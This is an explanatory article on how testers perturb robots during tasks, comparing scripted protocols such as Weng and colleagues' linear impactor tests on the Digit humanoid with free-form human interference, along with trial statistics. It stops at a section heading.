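# Scripted and Free-Form Human Perturbation in Tests of Physical Robot Policies

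## What a perturbation test of a robot consists of

A perturbation test measures whether a robot can still finish its task after something interferes with it. A tester pushes the robot's arm, moves the object it is reaching for, or swaps that object for another, then records whether the robot recovers. The robots in these tests usually run on a *policy*, a program (in most cases a trained neural network) that turns camera images and joint readings into movements. Engineers train a policy on examples of the task or by trial and error. They generally write no rule for what the arm should do when a cup slides away from it, so the direct way to find out is to move the cup during a test.

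Many robustness tests change the lighting, the table or the objects before the robot starts, then leave it alone during the task. Pakdamansavoji (2026) observes in *CALVIN-MAX*, a benchmark that runs entirely in simulation, that almost all earlier simulated benchmarks work this way, so they show whether a policy can operate in a changed world but not whether it can keep going when the world changes during the task. *HOST* (2026), a paper on a robot that learns a task from one video of a person doing it, reports results for both kinds of test. Performance fell by 1% under new lighting, 4% with unfamiliar objects, 6% in a new scene and 9% when a person disturbed the robot during the task. There is no common scale for comparing a change of lighting with a shove, though, so this ordering applies to those four changes and is weak evidence about interference in general.

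### One rollout, step by step

A single attempt at the task is a *rollout*. If the task is to pick up a cup, the tester first puts the cup on a marked spot, the arm in its rest position, and the camera and lights where they were last time. Then the tester starts the policy, which repeatedly takes in an image, computes movements and executes them. Most current policies compute a short sequence of movements at once and execute several of them before taking in the next image, which delays their reaction to anything that happens in between.

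As the gripper comes down, the tester slides the cup ten centimetres to the left. That deliberate change is the *perturbation*, and the moment it begins is its *onset*. The arm may keep moving towards the empty spot for a moment. It then follows the cup, closes the gripper on empty air, or knocks the cup over.

Tests differ in their rules for when an attempt ends. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025), a rollout ends when a human evaluator sees success, when the robot reaches a dangerous or irrecoverable state, or after 100 timesteps. *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (2025) describes a test in which a person holds out an object and moves it once the robot has started reaching. That run ends when the gripper closes, and closing too early counts as a failure. A robot that closes on air, opens its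 gripper and gets the cup on a second try would fail under the handover rule but would succeed under the first if it finished within 100 timesteps.

Testers also need a rule for trials that go wrong in uninformative ways, such as when a cup rolls off the table. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), which tests recovery from a shifted gripper and a shifted target, excludes trials in which the object leaves the robot's reach, becomes badly hidden from view, or ends up in a state from which the skill cannot recover. Excluding a trial is sensible if the tester's shove put the cup on the floor, but it makes the policy look better than it is if the robot's own clumsy reaction did. Pakdamansavoji is stricter and keeps cases where the change could not be applied, scoring them as usual so that every planned case still counts.

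Finally the tester resets the scene: cup back on its mark, arm back to rest.

### What testers do to the robot

Moving the target is the simplest perturbation. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a visible human hand moves a product to another position on the same shelf level as a robot reaches for it. The simulated blocks in Pakdamansavoji's benchmark move 6 or 12 centimetres, while *ActOR* (2026), a study of humanoid robots in operating rooms, moves the target at least half a metre. A tester can also move the object's destination.

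A tester can swap objects by exchanging the positions of two objects or by replacing one object with another. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another simulated benchmark, defines the first kind as two objects trading positions while their identities and the goal stay the same. It makes the exchange before the rollout starts, but a tester at a real table can do it while the arm is moving. Exchanging a cup and a bowl tests whether the policy goes to the cup or to the cup's old position. Replacing the cup with a mug tests whether the grasp adjusts to a new shape.

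Pushing the robot itself moves the arm somewhere the policy did not send it, without changing the scene. On a walking robot, the push is usually to the body, and papers on walking tend to call it a "disturbance". Software can also jolt the arm through its own joints, as in *Imagining Recovery* (2026), which draws a displacement of 0.12 to 0.32 radians (roughly 7 to 18 degrees) for each joint, then scales it down for joints where a large jolt would move the arm out of its workspace.

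The tester can also knock an object out of the gripper, so that the robot has to detect that the gripper is empty and go back a step. Another option is to block the arm's path with an obstacle, which has to be in place before the arm has passed. Some tests also change the lights, the camera position or the instruction during the task.

### From scripted to free-form

A perturbation test of a robot involves at least seven choices: the kind of perturbation, its size, its direction, its onset, who or what delivers it, how many attempts the tester makes, and when each attempt stops. Two laboratories can both report that they "moved the cup during execution" and still have run very different tests, because they made these choices differently. A laboratory can fix each choice beforehand or leave it to the tester. A *scripted protocol* sets the kind, size and timing of each perturbation before the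 rollout. In a *free-form protocol*, the tester decides during the rollout what to do and when. Most real tests lie somewhere in between, because a protocol can fix some choices and leave others open. For example, it can specify the direction precisely but let the tester judge the timing.

Here are three ways to run the cup test.

| Choice | Motorised slide | Marked spots | Open interference |
|---|---|---|---|
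| Kind | cup moves sideways | cup moves sideways | anything that does no damage |
| Size | 10 cm | about 10 cm, to a second mark | tester's choice |
| Direction | left | left | tester's choice |
| Onset | gripper 6 cm from the cup | as the gripper comes down, judged by eye | tester's choice |
| Deliverer | motor under the cup | one person, by hand | whoever is testing |
| Attempts | one slide per rollout, 20 rollouts | one slide per rollout, 20 rollouts | as many as the tester likes |
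| Stopping rule | cup lifted, or 30 seconds | cup lifted, or 30 seconds | tester calls the result |

Published tests fall at all three places in the table. The jolt in *Imagining Recovery* belongs near the left, because software draws its random size from a stated range and applies it at a scheduled moment, so the tester improvises nothing. The shelf test in *RobotAgentBench* belongs in the middle, because its description sets the kind of change and the rough moment, and a person does the rest by hand. *ARSTAG* (2026), a system that generates training data for robots, comes closer to the right-hand column. An operator moves a brick or a screw while the robot works, and the paper shows selected sequences in which the robot recovers, separately from the 40 trials used to calculate its success rate. These sequences show that the robot can recover, but not how often it does.

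Tests also differ in whether the tester interferes again after the robot has coped with a perturbation. In *ActOR*, each perturbation happens at most once and the robot's retries are undisturbed. A free-form tester might well keep moving the cup until the robot fails, which is a much harder test even if each movement is small.

The same perturbation rule can still produce different events for different policies. *ActOR* gives both of the methods it compares the same type of perturbation and the same random seed, but warns that the perturbations can still differ because they depend on what the robot does first, such as which object it approaches. In the cup test, the *trigger* (the rule that sets the onset) might be "move the cup when the gripper is 6 cm away". The cup then moves after four seconds with a fast policy and after nine with a slow one, and the arm may be coming from another side.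 Pakdamansavoji explicitly accepts this variation. Each case fixes the kind of change, its parameters and the trigger, and the program then works out the specific change from each policy's undisturbed run.

### Why the scene never resets exactly

*Repeatability* is agreement between results when the same laboratory repeats a test on the same robot, and *reproducibility* is agreement when a different laboratory runs it. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, argues that scoring rubrics are usually repeatable but not reproducible in this sense, calling them reproducible "inside a lab and not across two". Another laboratory can apply a criterion that specifies a distance, a duration and a trial count, but a rubric depends on judgement that colleagues may share without having written it down.

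Tests on a physical robot are hard to repeat exactly. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on refining policies through repeated physical trials, states that real rollouts "cannot be reset to identical states", and names object placement, lighting and hardware wear as causes. If the tester puts the cup back three millimetres off its mark and the sunlight has changed since the last attempt, the policy's first image is slightly different. Its first movement may then differ too, which makes the next image differ a little more. Simulators can have a similar problem. In CALVIN, the simulator that Pakdamansavoji uses, restoring a saved state can leave objects up to a centimetre out of place. The benchmark therefore replays every run from the beginning, a method with no equivalent on a physical robot. In a check with no perturbation, 283 of 293 such replays matched the original exactly.

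The best-known example comes from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024), in which a policy folded a T-shirt successfully in 13 of 20 rollouts. After the laboratory was reorganised, the policy failed all 8 further rollouts from the same starting scenes, matched by camera image. Going by these counts, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about once in 500 tries, so something in the room had very probably changed, though the paper does not identify it. The cause is known for an effect reported in *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark of policies that move objects between bins. One policy's completion rate differed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and the bin were on the same side or on opposite sides, which was more than the gap between the two policies being compared.

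Testers can partly control how the starting scene varies between trials. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, evaluators periodically compare the live camera image with images from the training demonstrations and adjust the scene when they no longer match. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) restores each layout from reference photographs, but its evaluators dropped five planned sets of trials because they could not reproduce the layouts reliably. A perturbation test must also reproduce the perturbation, and a person who slides a cup ten centimetres in one trial may slide it nine in another and start half a second later.

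### What evaluators should report

Kress-Gazit and colleagues, of Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, wrote the recommendations that later papers on robot testing most often follow or argue with. They recommend that evaluators write down what counts as success before they begin, and that the person who writes the criteria not be the person who scores. As an example of what happens without written criteria, the paper describes three of its authors watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over as it put it down. Two called this a failure and one a success. The paper also recommends that evaluators match starting scenes with image overlays or marks on the table. They should alternate between policies within one session, without knowing which policy is running, so that a change in the light or in the evaluator's mood affects all the policies equally.

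The rest concerns what to publish:

- the definition of success, for the whole task and for its stages
- the number of rollouts in each condition, and not only a percentage
- the timing of the evaluation, including whether it ran in one session or over several days
- the starting scenes, and how they relate to the scenes in the training data
- a statistical analysis
- a description of how the robot failed, and how often

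Raw counts matter because a comparison of success rates is less certain when there are few rollouts. In the paper's data, two policies for flipping and serving a pancake succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 rollouts, which leaves an 11% probability that the second policy is better. Ten times as many rollouts at nearly the same rates would settle which is better. Results for each stage matter too, because a success rate alone would hide that a third policy flipped the pancake in all 23 rollouts but served it in only 4.

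Some recent papers follow this advice closely. In *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on choosing which training data to collect, the evaluators scored all policies together on 50 starting scenes held out from data collection. They ran the policies under anonymous labels and cited the drop from 13 of 20 to 0 of 8 as their reason for alternating. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the operator likewise ran every version of the policy in random order on one starting scene before moving to the next.

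Reporting practice more widely has changed less. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 prominent papers with physical robots and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. The exception he names is the Toyota Research Institute's examination of its own large multitask policies, which used 50 physical rollouts per condition. Eight of the 13 papers came out before the 2024 recommendations and could hardly have followed them, but the reporting in the five later papers looks the same. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) similarly reports that physical evaluations are often limited to 10 to 60 trials and do not state whether the comparison is statistically valid. In Abuelsamen's survey, 19 of the 89 papers that report experiments on a real robot never say how many trials they ran. About two thirds of the papers from 2025 onward give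 a trial count, compared with three fifths of earlier papers, but the counts have not grown. He also notes that the recommendations set no minimum number of trials.

The recommendations leave a larger gap for perturbation tests, because they treat the starting scene as the thing to control and give no advice on changes that a tester makes during a rollout. A paper can therefore satisfy much of the list without describing the perturbation. *HiFun* (Huang, Huai and colleagues, 2026) tested six tasks, divided between two different robot hands, with 20 perturbation trials per task. It reports 20 successes out of 20 on four tasks and 18 on the other two, and describes what went wrong in the failures. Some of the perturbations were "approach-phase displacements", in which the target moved while the arm was approaching it. The evaluation protocol gives no distance or direction for these movements,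 and no timing more exact than the approach phase.

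## The case for fixed perturbation schedules

The people who argue hardest for fixing perturbations in advance mostly test walking robots. A fall is an unmistakable failure that testers can count, and a shove is the natural way to cause one. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*. They complain that for decades researchers have demonstrated balance by pushing robots by hand, kicking them, dragging them with ropes, prodding them with hockey sticks and throwing yoga balls at them. They grant that these demonstrations are intuitive and sometimes impressive. But if testers don't know how hard the shove was, they can't tell whether one robot balances better than another, or whether a change to its software helped. Even with falling as the only failure of concern, they write,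 one does not necessarily know if a robot "works", "works well", or "works well enough".

### What the equipment must do

Weng and colleagues start with the machine that delivers the push. They describe a perturbation as u = g(x, a; ω), where u is the push that reaches the robot and g is the equipment. The push depends on x, the part of the robot's state that affects it (mainly where its body is), on a, the operator's setting, such as an air pressure or the height from which a pendulum drops, and on ω, any randomness the equipment adds. They ask that the equipment be adaptive, repeatable and fair.

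Equipment is *adaptive* if it can deliver useful perturbations to many kinds of robot. Weng and colleagues criticize ordinary pendulums for not being adaptive. Gravity and the size of the rig limit how hard a pendulum can hit, so it suits small, stationary targets better than large or moving ones.

*Repeatable* requires that the equipment add no randomness, so the same setting always produces the same push, and that a small change in the setting produce only a small change in the push. Without the second requirement, a tester could not raise the severity in even steps. A person pushing by hand meets neither requirement, since nobody can deliver the same shove twice or make the next one exactly 5% harder.

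*Fair* means that, for a given setting and robot position, the equipment alone determines the push, regardless of the robot's mechanics or software. A hand push can be unfair in a way that is easy to miss, because the person pushing feels the robot give way and may follow through or ease off. A robot that yields can therefore receive a different push from one that braces.

They also criticise simulated pushes, where a researcher can apply any force for any length of time. These forces often keep pointing in the same direction while the robot's body turns, which no physical object striking the robot would do.

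### Thirty-six impacts on a humanoid

Their candidate is the linear impactor, a machine that drives a weight along a straight line into a target. Injury researchers use these machines on crash-test dummies and sports helmets, and the team borrowed one already used for this. Compressed air drives its 6.4 kg ram, and the operator sets the speed by adjusting the pressure. Between 1.5 and 4.4 metres per second, the ram's peak speed rose linearly with pressure, with an error of less than 0.1 m/s.

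The ram struck Digit, a two-legged humanoid made by Agility Robotics, from the front while it walked on the spot. The centre of the ram's face was 99.2 cm above the floor, and foam on both the robot and the ram protected Digit's sensors. A loose tether to an overhead rail kept the robot from hitting the ground, so the team used the operator's observation and the recorded motion of the robot's body to judge whether it would have fallen.

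They tested three controllers, as engineers usually call the policies of walking robots:

- a controller that engineers designed around a simplified model of walking
- a learned controller, in which a planner trained by trial and error directs a similar low-level program
- an earlier version of the manufacturer's own software, whose workings are not public

The air pressure in each series started at about 50 pounds per square inch and rose gradually to at most 95. A series ended after two falls in a row, to spare the robot further damage. The learned controller fell twice in a row soonest and received 9 impacts, compared with 13 for the model-based controller and 14 for the manufacturer's.

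### Why momentum and not force

Researchers commonly describe a push by its force, especially in simulation. Weng and colleagues argue that this is unfair for an impact, and that the tester should specify momentum, which is mass times speed. A 6.4 kg ram moving at 4 m/s has a momentum of 25.6 kg·m/s.

The force depends on how quickly the ram loses that momentum. For illustration, suppose a stiff robot stops the ram in 0.02 seconds. The average force is then 25.6 ÷ 0.02 = 1,280 newtons. If a robot that gives way takes 0.04 seconds to stop the same ram, the average force is 640 newtons, even though the tester did the same thing both times. Something similar happened with Digit, where the ram slowed faster against the manufacturer's controller than against the model-based one, particularly at high speeds. A test that required 1,000 newtons would have to hit the yielding robot harder, which would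 penalise its controller for absorbing the blow well.

The argument has two limits. First, the robot can receive more momentum than the ram carries at impact, because some of the rams bounced back. A 6.4 kg ram that arrives at 4 m/s and rebounds at 0.5 m/s has given the robot 6.4 × 4.5 = 28.8 kg·m/s. Second, the argument covers only impacts. *HAFO* (2025), a paper on humanoids that work under heavy external forces, applies constant forces and one-second pushes from eight directions, and raises the force until the robot loses its balance. For a pull that lasts several seconds, force is the quantity a tester can hold steady, and the momentum of the pulling object is of little use.

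Weng and colleagues report that the best of the three controllers, the model-based one, withstood 26.376 kg·m/s. They compare this with a published average of 26.506 kg·m/s for straight punches by Olympic boxers, but note that the two measurements differ in details such as the material of the striking surface. The comparison gives a layperson an idea of the scale but is too loose to support a claim about safety.

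### Near-identical impacts with different outcomes

The results for individual impacts are the hardest to reconcile with a simple pass mark. In this table, momentum is 6.4 kg times speed, except in the last row, where speed is calculated from the momentum given in the paper.

| Controller | Speed at impact (m/s) | Momentum (kg·m/s) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 3.214 | 20.570 | recovered |
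| Learned | 3.216 | 20.582 | fell |
| Manufacturer's | 3.89 | 24.90 | fell |
| Manufacturer's | 4.23 | 27.07 | recovered |
| Manufacturer's | 4.26 | 27.26 | fell (inferred) |
| Model-based | 4.12 | 26.376 | recovered |

The learned controller recovered from one impact and fell after another that was 0.002 m/s faster. The pressure setting controls the ram's speed only to within 0.1 m/s, about fifty times that difference, so no operator could have chosen one impact over the other. Under a rule that the robot "must withstand 3.2 m/s", this controller would have passed or failed by luck, and another laboratory checking either result might well have seen the opposite. A usable pass mark would have to be a rate, such as staying upright in 18 of 20 impacts at one setting.

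Something other than the ram must have differed between the two impacts, and Digit's stride is an obvious candidate. For each impact, the team recorded which foot was on the ground and whether the other was rising or coming down. They chose not to control the phase of the stride because they consider its variation part of the robot under test and think it unfair to force every robot into one phase. They do not try to explain why the outcomes differed, saying the cause was not their main concern.

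The paper's account of the manufacturer's controller is inconsistent. According to the text, the robot fell in two of the three impacts at 3.89, 4.23 and 4.26 m/s, and the falls were not at the highest speeds. But the figure captions describe a fall at 3.89 m/s and a recovery at 4.23 m/s. If there were two falls and the captions are right, the second fall was at 4.26 m/s, the highest of the three speeds. The main observation still holds, since the robot fell at 3.89 m/s and recovered at 4.23 m/s, a speed 9% higher. The paper also describes the model-based controller as "statistically best", which cannot mean that it survived the hardest impact, because it recovered from 26.376 kg·m/s and the manufacturer's controller recovered from 27.07 kg·m/s.

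Weng and colleagues call the study preliminary. Each controller received only 9 to 14 impacts, spread over a range of speeds, so there are too few repeats at any one speed to estimate how likely a fall is at 3.2 or 4.2 m/s. The tests covered one robot, struck from one direction while it walked on the spot.

The procedure also still relied on human operators. With the model-based and learned controllers, an operator helped bring Digit to its mark before it began walking on the spot. The manufacturer's controller stands still when told to walk at zero speed, so an operator kept sending it speed commands of at most 0.1 m/s to keep it stepping near the mark. This controller's behaviour at the moment of impact therefore depended partly on the operator's commands. Weng and colleagues defend such help by comparing it to tests of driver-assistance systems, in which an expert driver brings the car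 up to speed before the test begins.

The robot's drift also affected the impacts. The ram reached its peak speed shortly before contact, on average 0.018 seconds before with the manufacturer's controller and 0.072 seconds before with the model-based one. The ram's speed at contact therefore depended partly on the robot's drift, so the equipment met the fairness requirement only approximately. The team recorded the speed at contact, which corrects the description of each impact but cannot make the impacts equal.

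### An earlier machine

Before this study, Monteleone, Negrello and colleagues had proposed a standard pushing machine in *Dysturbance*, a motorized pendulum for EUROBENCH, a European project to build shared tests for walking robots. Its shape comes from the Charpy machine, which engineers have used since the nineteenth century to measure how much energy a material absorbs as it breaks. The motor lets the pendulum push the robot slowly, strike it quickly or apply a force that varies over time.

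Several of their requirements resemble those of Weng and colleagues. The machine must be able to adjust its contact point and strength for robots of different sizes, and it must rely only on its own sensors so that results do not depend on what each robot can measure about itself. Their approach to repeatability is more practical because they specify parts that other laboratories could buy. They also require an enclosed test space that no operator can enter during a test, which rules out pushing by hand.

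They reported pilot results from a simpler, freely swinging pendulum that struck Alter-Ego, a humanoid that balances on two wheels, from gradually greater heights. Sensors recorded the pendulum's angle and the force at contact. Below about 500 newtons the robot always stayed up, between about 500 and 700 it stayed up at least 60% of the time, and above 700 it fell at least 40% of the time. These three zones describe the behaviour better than a single pass mark would, because they allow for a range in which the same blow only sometimes topples the robot. The boundaries are in newtons, though, so the objection about force applies to them. A stiffer robot struck from the same height would register a higher force, so a 500-newton blow would not be the same test for it as for Alter-Ego.

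The team also measured how far the robot travelled while regaining its balance. A robot that rolls two metres across a room to stay upright passes the test but may still hit someone.

### From a machine to a standard

Weng is also the technical contact for WK86916, a proposed standard test method for legged robots under disturbance. ASTM (2023), which publishes voluntary technical standards, announced the proposal in July 2023. Weng described the aim as a community-wide consensus on how well such robots should withstand disturbances. The proposal has moved slowly. Its official page, ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023), gives a start date of 22 June 2023, and its ballot and status fields were blank in February 2026. The responsible committee's list, ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems*, showed no active standards and only one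 proposal, WK86916.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, August 2026) still refers to WK86916 as a work item and describes a test under it in which a swinging pendulum struck a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot running its manufacturer's software. Besides falls, a test like this can measure how far the robot has moved and turned once it is steady again. These measurements distinguish between two robots that both stay upright, so each trial tells the tester more.

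The paper is mainly about how much a tester can conclude from few trials. For a success rate measured over t independent trials under the same conditions, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate within √(ln(2/α) / (2t)) of the measured one, with confidence 1 − α. At 95% confidence, 13 trials give a margin of 38 percentage points in each direction. Even if all 13 impacts on Digit's model-based controller had been at one speed, they would have given only a rough estimate of its chance of falling.

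Chen and Weng narrow the margin with a betting method. For every candidate value μ of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that μ is wrong. Each real result y multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(y − μ), where λ is the stake, chosen with guidance from a collection of simulators. At 95% confidence, the method discards a candidate once its gambler holds 20 units, and the remaining candidates form the interval. Poor simulators make the interval wider but never invalid. The interval also stays valid if the tester checks the results after every trial and stops at will, which would invalidate an ordinary interval. The intervals were about 52% narrower on average than those of nine other methods. The gain was 32% with 30 or fewer trials and 10% with ten or fewer, so the method would help little in a test as short as Digit's.

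A scripted test lets the laboratory attach a margin of error to its result, which is a stronger argument for scripts than tidiness. The calculation requires the trials to be independent draws from the same distribution, and they are not if the tester changes the push in response to the robot's last recovery.

A study group on humanoid robots at the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, reached similar conclusions by considering safety rules. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, Keller, et al., 2025) identifies stability as the critical bottleneck. Existing rules for machinery rate a safety function by how many dangerous failures it has per hour. That works for a sensor that may break, but a strong enough push can make a humanoid fall even when all its parts are working. The group therefore recommends rating the robot by its success rate on defined tests and setting safety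 thresholds once those tests exist. A robot meant for public spaces might need to withstand more than a robot that works among trained staff.

The group sketches six example tests:

- standing still under pushes and pulls, on flat, sloping and uneven surfaces
- walking over varied ground and around obstacles
- carrying loads of different weights and shapes
- handling objects without losing balance
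- recovering after someone deliberately destabilises the robot
- physical contact with a person, such as a handover

For the standing test, the group suggests measuring the largest force or torque the robot withstands, how far it sways and how long it takes to recover. It leaves the duration of the push and the point of contact to whoever writes the standard. Prather and Keller report that, as of September 2025, no published standard test method dealt specifically with humanoids. They also report that an ISO working group had begun drafting a safety standard, ISO/AWI 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively. *Realizing Humanoid Robot Standards* (2025), a workshop held the following month at Humanoids 2025, still listed how to measure stability and how to compare two controllers among its open questions.

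Competitions might also have established a common push. RoboCup's *RC HL 2024 Rules* (2024), the rule book for its humanoid football league, included push recovery as a technical challenge for the largest robots only. The organisers merged that league with another for 2026 (RoboCup, *Humanoid Soccer League*, 2026). The new league's event page (RoboCup, 2026) mentions an open research challenge that the teams judged by vote, but does not mention push recovery.

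Laboratories still push robots by hand. *Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture* (2026) compares four controllers with ten trials per condition. The researchers applied pulls through a force gauge, in ranges such as 40 to 60 newtons, but they pushed by hand without measuring the force, using a plastic pipe for pushes on the robot's hands. Two baseline controllers survived 0 and 3 of 10 pushes with the pipe, while the researchers' own two versions survived 9 and 8. Gaps that large probably reflect a real difference, but the reader has to trust that the person holding the pipe pushed equally hard each time. To rule out weaker loading in the pulls on the hands, the researchers repeated the pull on one of their own controllers at 50 to 70 newtons, well above the 20 to 40 that the baselines faced. It survived all ten trials at both levels. They could not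 run the same check on the pushes because they had not measured the force.

### A script carried out by hand

Robot arms that handle objects need a different kind of perturbation, because testers usually move the object instead of the robot. ASTM (2024) has also proposed a practice, WK92144, for disturbing the workpiece that a mobile robot arm is handling, using an example apparatus, and for documenting the disturbance. Most manipulation laboratories have no such apparatus, but they can still write a script and have a person carry it out.

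Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, provide a clear example. Their method, SiLRI, trains a robot arm by trial and error while a person watches and takes over when it goes wrong. They compared SiLRI with three other methods. HG-Dagger only imitates the person's demonstrations and corrections, while HIL-SERL and ConRFT also learn by trial and error. For four tasks they wrote a rule for the disturbance:

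- Closing a bin: as the gripper approaches the lid, the tester moves the bin to one of five poses, with three trials for each.
- Pushing a T-shaped block: while the robot is pushing, the tester moves the block in one of five directions, with three trials for each.
- Hanging a decorative knot: just before the robot picks up the knot, the tester moves it to one of five positions.
- Picking up a spoon: just before the robot takes the spoon, the tester slides it left or right along the rim of its bowl.

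Each method had 15 trials per task. The table gives the reported rates as counts out of 15, first with the object left alone and then with the disturbance.

| Task | HG-Dagger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close bin | 14 → 1 | 14 → 5 | 15 → 7 | 15 → 14 |
| Push T-shaped block | 8 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 7 → 4 | 10 → 7 |
| Hang knot | 8 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 15 → 8 |
| Pick up spoon | 13 → 4 | 7 → 4 | 13 → 9 | 13 → 12 |

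The bin task shows that even a simple script can reveal differences between methods that a stationary test misses. All four methods closed the stationary bin at least 14 times out of 15, but when the bin moved, they ranged from 1 success to 14. Scripted perturbation also helped locate a weakness in SiLRI. Its performance dropped on the knot task mainly because the gripper failed to close after the arm had correctly moved above the knot. Zhao and colleagues attribute this failure to the simple imitation method that controls the gripper.

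With 15 trials, small gaps in success counts are weak evidence of a real difference. SiLRI succeeded 14 times on the moving bin and ConRFT 7, and by an exact test a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap of 12 to 9 on the spoon would arise by chance about two times in five. The zeros on the knot task don't show how disturbances affect HIL-SERL and ConRFT, because neither could hang the knot even when it stayed still.

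The rules specify the kind of change, the number of variants and the rough timing, but not the distances. The tester must also judge when "just before the robot is about to pick it up" is. Weng and colleagues would object that a tester who moves the spoon a moment earlier for one method gives that method more time to react. This objection is fair for the spoon result, where a few trials decide the ranking. Timing errors are a much less plausible explanation for a gap between 1 success and 14.

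### Training for the test

A developer who knows the perturbations in advance can train for them. Developers of walking robots already train with simulated pushes. In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026), for example, the training program changes the robot's horizontal speed by up to 0.5 m/s at random intervals of up to five seconds and applies random forces of up to 25 newtons to its torso. A developer would only need to change these settings to include a standard push.

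Such a program could easily cover the impacts on Digit. Prather and Keller put the average weight of current humanoids at 66 kg. A 6.4 kg ram that arrives at 4 m/s and stops on impact would change the speed of a 66 kg robot by 25.6 ÷ 66, or about 0.4 m/s, which is within the range of those training pushes. The ram also tips the robot because it strikes well above the floor, so the impact is not equivalent to a training push. Still, developers can simulate a blow on the scale of a boxer's punch thousands of times before the robot receives one.

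A good score on the listed pushes may stop predicting how the robot copes with other disturbances. In the bin task, HG-Dagger closed the bin 14 times out of 15 under the conditions it had trained on, but only once when the bin moved. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to imitation methods' tendency to overfit to a limited set of situations. A policy trained on five known bin movements might overfit to those five in the same way. This is an inference from a related failure, and testing it would require perturbations from outside the list.

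One reply is that a test can be meant to make developers train for it. If a factory wants humanoids that stay upright after a collision of a certain momentum, a standard that leads every developer to train for that collision serves its purpose. This works as long as the list of tests covers the hazards of the robot's workplace. Prather and Keller concede that it cannot cover all of them, because there are more combinations of task, surface and disturbance than anyone could write test methods for. They also say that no one has explicitly proven that a humanoid that does well on pre-defined tests also does well in a real workplace. They believe the two are meaningfully correlated and ask for research on how closely. They also want measures of stability that apply to any movement, so that a robot can monitor its own margin of stability while it works.

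The robot's own variability also offers some protection against a policy that has learned one exact event. Weng and colleagues left the phase of Digit's stride uncontrolled, so a developer who trains for their ram has to train for impacts at every point in the stride. This does not protect against a policy that can withstand a frontal blow at chest height but not a tug from behind.

The best answer is to fix the equipment and the rules but vary the settings. A tester can meet all three requirements without publishing a list of speeds in advance. A laboratory can draw the speed, height and direction of each impact at random before the session, keep them from the developer, and publish them afterwards. The protocol is still scripted, because every perturbation is set before the rollout begins. Weng and colleagues plan to combine the impactor with algorithms that choose the tests, and *Rethink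 Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025), which Weng also co-wrote, applies this kind of adaptive testing to robot arms, automated vehicles and humanoids. Random settings add noise, since one policy may draw easier impacts than another, so the tester should give every policy in a comparison the same draws. Zhao and colleagues could easily have done this by choosing five new bin poses for the test session and using the same five for all four methods.

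## The case for improvised interference by testers

Even when a laboratory chooses perturbations at random, it chooses them from ranges that someone set, and a machine can tug a robot from behind only if someone thought to include that. A free-form protocol has no preset list, so developers cannot train for the test in advance, and testers can try things that nobody planned.

### Why a person might find more

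People can aim at a weakness they see. *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019) makes this argument about training. Its robot arm learned to grasp objects while a person tried to pull them out of the gripper, a role another robot had played in earlier work. The paper argues that people start with an advantage because they can see how the gripper holds the object and already know something about its shape and physics. If the gripper holds a cup by the rim, for instance, a person might tap the base, where a small force has the most leverage, while a script would push wherever its author had told it to. However, the people in this study applied simulated forces in a virtual environment, so it does not show how well testers find the weak point of a physical grip.

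A program can also react to the robot. *Tripwire* (2026) introduces RoboHD, a simulated benchmark in which a virtual person shares a kitchen with a mobile robot and can get in its way. It has 168 scenes (42 tasks, each with four types of disturbance), and every method starts a given scene from the same state. The virtual person can react only in ways its programmers foresaw, so human testers still have an advantage, though a smaller one.

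People also try combinations that nobody listed. Wang, Ung and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPlayground*, object to benchmarks in which a few experts fix every task and every definition of success. Outside benchmarks, they argue, people judge competence by watching an attempt, then tightening a constraint, rewording the goal or changing what counts as success. Their system lets anyone describe a block-moving task in plain English and turns the description into a simulated test that others can rerun. Each contributor wrote up to 50 tasks, and the team measured how much the tasks differed in meaning. The variety within one person's tasks grew at first but soon levelled off. When the team pooled ten tasks from each person, variety kept growing as people joined, even with the last three contributors.

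This is a better argument for having many testers than for giving one tester more freedom, since a single improviser runs out of ideas. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) similarly notes that relying on people to red-team language models, which means attacking them on purpose to find flaws, limits the range of problems found. Its own method for robots uses software to edit real camera images, for example by adding a trash can to the scene.

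The last argument is that testers resemble the people a deployed robot will meet. Published versions of it usually focus on where the tests take place. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, contrast academic testing in controlled laboratories with their own tests in offices, libraries, parks, homes, food courts and factories. But they hired up to 30 full-time operators to run those tests, and someone who works with robots all day probably gets in a robot's way differently from someone reaching past the arm for a mug.

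This argument also conflicts with the one about aiming. A tester who taps the cup where the grip is weakest is a good adversary but a poor stand-in for a bystander, who bumps the arm from whatever side they happen to be on. RoboHD models the bystander and counts a rollout as a success only if the robot finishes the task without touching the person. A free-form protocol should specify which role testers play, because a failure rate against an adversary is weak evidence of how often the robot will fail around ordinary people.

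### RoboArena and the free choice of scenes

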